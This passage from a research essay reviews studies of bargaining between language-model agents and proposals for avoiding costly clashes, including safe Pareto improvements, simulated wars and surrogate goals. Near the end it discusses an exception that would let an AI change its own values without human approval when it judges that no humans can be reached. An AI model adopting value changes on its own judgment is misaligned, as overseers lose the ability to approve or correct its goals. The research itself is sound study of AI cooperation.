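Other studies also find that language models are agreeable, which sometimes leads them to accept worse deals. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models bargained conservatively and accepted most offers. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested them as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks. Claude reached a Pareto-optimal or nearly Pareto-optimal deal in 21.2% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5%. For each model, only about 8% of deals were both efficient and fair.

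Language models find it harder to coordinate when their preferences conflict. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they are surprisingly cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma but coordinate poorly in Bach or Stravinsky. Stastny and colleagues found something similar with much simpler agents. Repetition helps some models more than others. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), agents played a similar game repeatedly, and by the end those running on Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly, while those running on Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed.

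### Do different models clash more than copies of the same model?

If agents coordinate best with partners that reason as they do, different models should clash more often than copies. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape et al., 2026) tests 23 open-weight models in all 276 possible pairs, including each model with itself. Each pair played five rounds of a demand game over $1, and after every round the players saw each other's demand and reasoning. The paper also measures how similarly the two models represent the same texts internally, on a scale from 0 to 1. An increase from 0 to 1 was associated with payoffs 14% to 30% higher, depending on the texts. The association remained after controlling for the difference between the two models' demands, so similar demands alone don't explain it. This fits DiGiovanni's suggestion that agents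 predict others in their own cluster best, though the study is correlational.

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) found the opposite. Two models shared a pool of resources that each needed for private projects. Each sent up to five messages, and then both ordered at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the supply, both got nothing. The table shows how often this overordering happened in the scenarios with the most conflict.

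| Pair | Rounds that ended in a clash |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini with itself | 22.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 30.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with itself | 38.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 Mini | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini with Qwen 3.5 Flash | 16.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% |

Every mixed pair clashed less often than either of its models did with a copy of itself, although for Qwen and Sonnet the difference was tiny. Yao and colleagues think that differences in behaviour may help when goals conflict. That would make sense in a game like Chicken, where two copies of a model may both insist, but one model in a mixed pair may be more willing to yield. They tested only three models, though, so the result may depend on which ones they chose.

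Whether the models could exchange messages mattered more than which model they were paired with. When copies of the same model could not exchange messages, about 78% of the high-conflict rounds ended in a clash, compared with about 30% when they could. The models also tended to choose the focal point, an equal split, even when another division would have earned more.

### Has anyone tested normative disagreement in language models?

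None of these experiments directly tests agents with different standards of fairness. The demand games that Affonso and Potter and colleagues used are symmetric, so the common standards of fairness all allow an even split. Yao and colleagues built their scenarios so that each player could earn the same amount alone and the best joint plan could favour either of them, which removes most of the grounds for a principled dispute.

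Some researchers give the two sides different attitudes. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), one model proposed a split and another accepted or rejected it. Two agents told to be fair always reached a deal, and two greedy ones did so in 93.7% of games. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) reports more failures, with 330 of 1,080 negotiations between driving agents ending without agreement. Pairs with fairness-oriented objectives generally agreed more often than pairs of aggressive agents. But greed and aggression are not rival ideas of fairness, so an agent's failure to agree with a greedy partner is an ordinary conflict of interest.

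*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) comes closest to testing this question. Two language models debated for three rounds over how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators and other scarce resources among eight patients. The researchers gave one model documents on an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or egalitarianism, and designed the problem so that the frameworks would recommend different allocations. Its partner had either no assigned framework or instructions to favour certain demographic groups over clinical need. The model with the framework moderated a biased partner's proposals without fully converting it. However, the study never paired a utilitarian model with an egalitarian one, and because each model submitted its own final allocation, the two did not share a loss if they failed to agree.

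## What could limit the damage when demands do not fit together?

Norm-adaptive agents need at least one standard of fairness that both accept, and their flexibility makes them easy to exploit. Other proposals let each agent keep its own idea of fairness and try to reduce the damage when those ideas conflict.

### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested accepting an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. Suppose two agents get 8 each without a deal, and one of them thinks 12 each would be fair. It should refuse a deal that gives it 11 and the other agent 13, because accepting would reward others for inflating their idea of fairness. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other. The other agent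 then gets less than 12, so it hasn't gained by insisting, and both still get more than 8.

Yudkowsky later gave a version that uses probabilities. A proposer demands 60 out of 100 and leaves 40 to a responder who thinks 50 is fair. The responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. At exactly 5/6, the proposer would expect 60 × 5/6 = 50, the same as from a fair demand, so any lower probability makes demanding 60 worse for the proposer than demanding 50.

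If the responder accepts a demand for 60 out of 100 with 82% probability, the proposer expects 49.2 and the responder 32.8. Compared with an even split of 50 each, the proposer loses 0.8 and the responder loses 17.2. The responder could get 40 by always accepting, but then every proposer would demand 60. If a refusal starts a war that each side values at −50, the responder can accept more often, just under 10/11 of the time, and still leave the proposer worse off than with an even split. At that rate, the responder expects about 32, and about one unfair demand in eleven ends in war.

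In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed a rule without a deliberate penalty, under which each player gets what the other thinks it deserves. If A thinks 60–40 is fair and B thinks 50–50 is, A gets 50, B gets 40, and 10 goes to waste. A can't gain by claiming more, because B's opinion determines A's share. Another commenter objected that claiming more doesn't hurt A either. If A claims 90, A still gets 50 while B drops to 10, so a slightly spiteful agent would make that claim, and any agent could threaten to. Even a tiny penalty of Yudkowsky's kind removes this temptation. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalises Yudkowsky's idea to any number of players.

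A responder can accept at random only if it is still free to accept after hearing the demand. If two AIs have each locked in an unconditional demand for 60, neither can accept the other's demand.

### Keeping the demands and replacing the war

Suppose these two AIs go to war. Each has an even chance of winning the whole prize of 100, and each loses 100 in the fighting, so each expects 50 − 100 = −50. They could instead agree in advance to simulate the war and honour the result. Each would still have an even chance of winning 100 but would lose nothing in fighting, so each would expect 50.

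Clifton takes the idea of a simulated war from the political scientist Robert Powell. Suppose the prize is worth d, a real war reduces each side's payoff by c, and one side wins with probability p. The two sides' expected payoffs from a real war are then pd − c and (1 − p)d − c. A simulated war gives them pd and (1 − p)d, so each side gets c more, whatever its chance of winning. The sides need to agree on p or trust the same simulator. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

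Simulated conflict is an example of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a concept that the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. An SPI is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off than under their original strategies, whatever those were. If the AIs' demands are compatible, the agreement to simulate changes nothing, and if they clash, each AI gains 100.

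This makes an SPI easier to accept than a compromise. An AI that is sure its rival will yield would turn down an even split, but it can still agree to the simulation, because it loses nothing by agreeing if it is right and avoids a loss of 100 if it is wrong. The AIs don't have to agree on what is fair or on what would happen without the agreement.

### Surrogate goals

In 2017, Tobias Baumann proposed a related method, surrogate goals, which one side can adopt alone. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking her competitor Bob's business unless he leaves the market. Bob can prepare for such a threat by giving his AI agent a surrogate goal, which makes it care about Alice burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as about the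 advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

Alice has no reason to object to the surrogate goal, whereas she would lose out if Bob's agent committed to ignoring all threats. But she must believe that the agent really has this goal. She also has no reason to threaten it instead of the original goal if both threats work equally well. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal, so that Alice does a little better by threatening it.

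Both AIs in the war example could use the same method. Each creates a successor to bargain for it and gives that successor a strong aversion to some harmless event. The successors threaten each other with these events and value a clash at −50, the same as a war. They therefore have the same reasons as before to demand 60 or to settle for 40. If both demand 60, they carry out their threats and neither gets the prize, but the original AIs value this outcome at 0 instead of −50.

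Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can be given such a goal. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. Each scenario has three versions: an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The aim was for a model to give in to the money-burning threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one, without becoming more responsive to pointless threats. (In early trials even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to instruct them not to.)

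Describing the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples of the desired responses, worked much better. Splitting the task into three separate conversations also worked much better. In the first, the model checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat. In the second, it rewrites that threat as the equivalent ordinary threat. In the third, it responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original, so it can't refuse on the grounds that the original threat is harmless.

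The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios the researchers wrote, where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The models tested, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old. The researchers also wrote every threat in advance, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real threatener would choose to target the surrogate.

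### Would a cheaper conflict invite higher demands?

SPIs could encourage bolder demands, as a milder penalty for clashing did in the earlier game of Chicken. If the two AIs chose their demands knowing that a clash would lead only to a simulated war worth 50 to each, each would do better by demanding 60 than 40, whatever the other did. This would be harmless between the two of them, since the simulation divides the prize evenly on average. But the same high demand could start a real war with an AI that had not agreed to simulate. Other agents may also refuse to join an SPI if they expect it to make their counterparts demand more.

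The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering two conditions on an agent's demands that might offer reassurance. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart joins the safe Pareto improvement (SPI). Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not join. An agent that always demands 60, but would have demanded 50 with that knowledge, meets only the first condition. Researchers disagree about whether participation independence is enough.

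Another solution is to change all the payoffs together, so that nobody gains by demanding more. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) demonstrates this with a game of Chicken. Player 2 has an extra option that it would never choose, because swerving is always better for it. That option gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing, a higher total than any other outcome. The players commit to a set of real moves and payments for each possible result of Chicken, then play the game on paper to determine which set applies.

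| Result on paper | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only player 1 dares on paper, player 2 takes the extra option, and player 1 keeps 5 of the 8 and gives player 2 the other 3. If both dare on paper, they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. As in Nash's axiom about the scale of utility, such a change does not affect which choice is best. In the mixed equilibrium, each player still dares with probability 1/6, but now expects a payoff of about 3.83 instead of 2.67.

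Such an agreement isn't always possible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from 3 to 9 options per player. The method Oesterheld and Conitzer described in 2022 produced an SPI in about 6% of them, while token games (games on paper like this one) with payments produced one in about 46%. But in 71% of the games where payments made an SPI possible, only one player could gain. Random payoffs are also a poor guide to how often SPIs would exist in real disputes.

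Without the extra option, this game of Chicken has no SPI of this kind, because every outcome except the crash already has the highest possible total, 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the players sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both dare on paper. In that case, the players choose an outcome worth 6 in total, pay out the 24, and end up with −9 each, as if they had crashed. Daring is as risky as before, so they have no reason to do it more often. If the buyer expects each player to dare with probability 1/6, the contract is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3, which the players receive in advance and keep. This assumes that the players can pay whatever they owe, which may be unrealistic if the alternative is a devastating war.

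### Would each agent choose an SPI on its own?

An SPI benefits everyone if they all adopt it, but each agent also needs a reason to do so. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study this question with renegotiation programs. Such a program contains a default strategy, for example "demand 60", and works as follows:

1. It reads the other program and plays its default if the other program cannot renegotiate.
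2. Otherwise, it works out what would happen if both programs played their defaults.
3. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, it plays its part in that improvement. If their proposals differ, it plays its default.

If renegotiation fails, the agent ends up where it would have been anyway, and if it succeeds, the agent does at least as well. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each agent therefore expects to do at least as well with a program that can renegotiate as with one that can't. The proof assumes that the agent is certain its counterpart won't punish it for using such a program.

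However, the programs may propose different improvements. An AI with a 70% chance of winning the war might accept only a lottery with those odds, while its rival insists on a coin toss. This disagreement, called the SPI selection problem, recreates the original bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments tend to make the selection problem harder, because they let the players argue over how to divide the gains.

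DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem by letting each agent's program propose a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, the programs choose a Pareto-optimal point within the overlap. The paper also identifies outcomes that each agent can safely add to its set, and these guarantee both agents at least the Pareto meet minimum, which is the lowest payoff each agent would receive in any Pareto-optimal outcome.

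One example is a meeting between two people who prefer different times. Slot 1 gives them payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, slot 3 gives them 1 each, and not meeting gives them nothing. Only slots 1 and 2 are Pareto-optimal, and the lowest payoff each player gets in either is 1, so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1). If their AI assistants insist on different favourites, they can fall back on slot 3.

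When two AIs can divide 100 in any proportion, giving everything to one of them is Pareto-optimal, so the lowest Pareto-optimal payoff for each is 0 and the minimum is (0, 0). AI A adds to its list the outcomes that give B exactly 0 and A at least 0. AI B adds those that give A exactly 0 and B at least 0. The only outcome on both lists is (0, 0). Each AI does 50 better there than in the war, but the outcome is no improvement in the basic demand game, where incompatible demands already give each AI 0.

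The paper defines the guarantee by which outcomes are Pareto-optimal, not by what the agents actually demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda describes it more generously, saying that no agent does worse than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. If both demand 60, that would seem to guarantee each agent 40, but the paper's definition gives (40, 40) only if the Pareto-optimal splits run no further than 60–40 and 40–60. A footnote in the agenda is closer to the paper, comparing the fallback with "conceding 100%".

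A guarantee of 40 would be easy to exploit when more extreme splits are possible. An agent that demanded 60 would get 60 if its rival yielded and 40 if the rival didn't, so it would have no reason to accept less. With a fallback of 0, the agent still risks losing the 40 it could have had by yielding. Yudkowsky's proposal avoids rewarding inflated demands in a similar way.

### How strong are the assumptions?

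Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, set out the main conditions for the guarantee:

- **Simultaneity:** the agents choose their programs independently, and neither treats its own choice as evidence about the other's.
- **Credibility:** both know that the programs are binding, for instance because they can read each other's code.
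- **Beliefs:** neither agent expects the other to bargain harder because it has offered a fallback.

The agents must also know each other's payoffs and possible strategies. Macé and colleagues first called the assumptions about beliefs mild, but since July 2026 have called them arguably strong.

The Center on Long-Term Risk says that unpublished work suggests the main argument doesn't depend on simultaneity, though it hasn't yet checked this precisely. It defends the assumption about beliefs by arguing that A can offer the fallback only to agents that don't bargain harder against SPI users, so B would lose the fallback by bargaining harder. But B might make higher demands of every agent that uses SPIs, whatever the details of A's program.

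Lukas Finnveden pointed out a more specific flaw in the 2024 algorithm. It offers the fallback to any program of the right type, however aggressively it renegotiates, so a counterpart has little to lose by being aggressive. The Center accepts that the algorithm needs reworking. Making the offer conditional seems to solve the problem, but nobody has confirmed this formally yet.

Even a corrected version could leave agents with higher starting demands. The theorem compares a program with the same program plus a fallback, and doesn't show that agents would still choose that program if they expected to have a fallback. In the mixed equilibrium between demanding 40 and demanding 60, replacing a war worth −50 with a fallback worth 0 raises the probability of a clash from about 3% to 11%. Unless something holds the demands fixed, this increase cancels the benefit of making clashes less harmful.

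### Could early decisions rule SPIs out?

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects capable AIs to use SPIs by default, but fears that they or their developers could accidentally make this impossible. Timing may matter, particularly for surrogate goals. An agent that already has a surrogate goal cares about the threats it will face, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. But an agent that fixes its demands before handing over to a successor with a surrogate goal can make reckless demands, because the threats won't target anything the original agent cares about. Others may then refuse to target the surrogate.

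A sensible safety rule could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. Developers might forbid the AI to change its values without human approval, and if a war had wiped out humanity, nobody could approve the change. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans, but the developers would have to trust the AI to judge correctly when the exception applies.

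The agenda includes plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs, fail to suggest an SPI when one would clearly help, or misunderstand what SPIs are. Other planned tests would check whether models make high-stakes commitments without looking for alternatives, even when they have time. The tests would start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. The Center wants to share the results with AI companies, but warns that training models to avoid hasty commitments could also delay the commitments that SPIs need.

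When the Center published the agenda in April 2026, it had a preliminary example but no evaluation results. Its researchers said that, in their experience, models were mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with substantial background material, but could help with some conceptual tasks.
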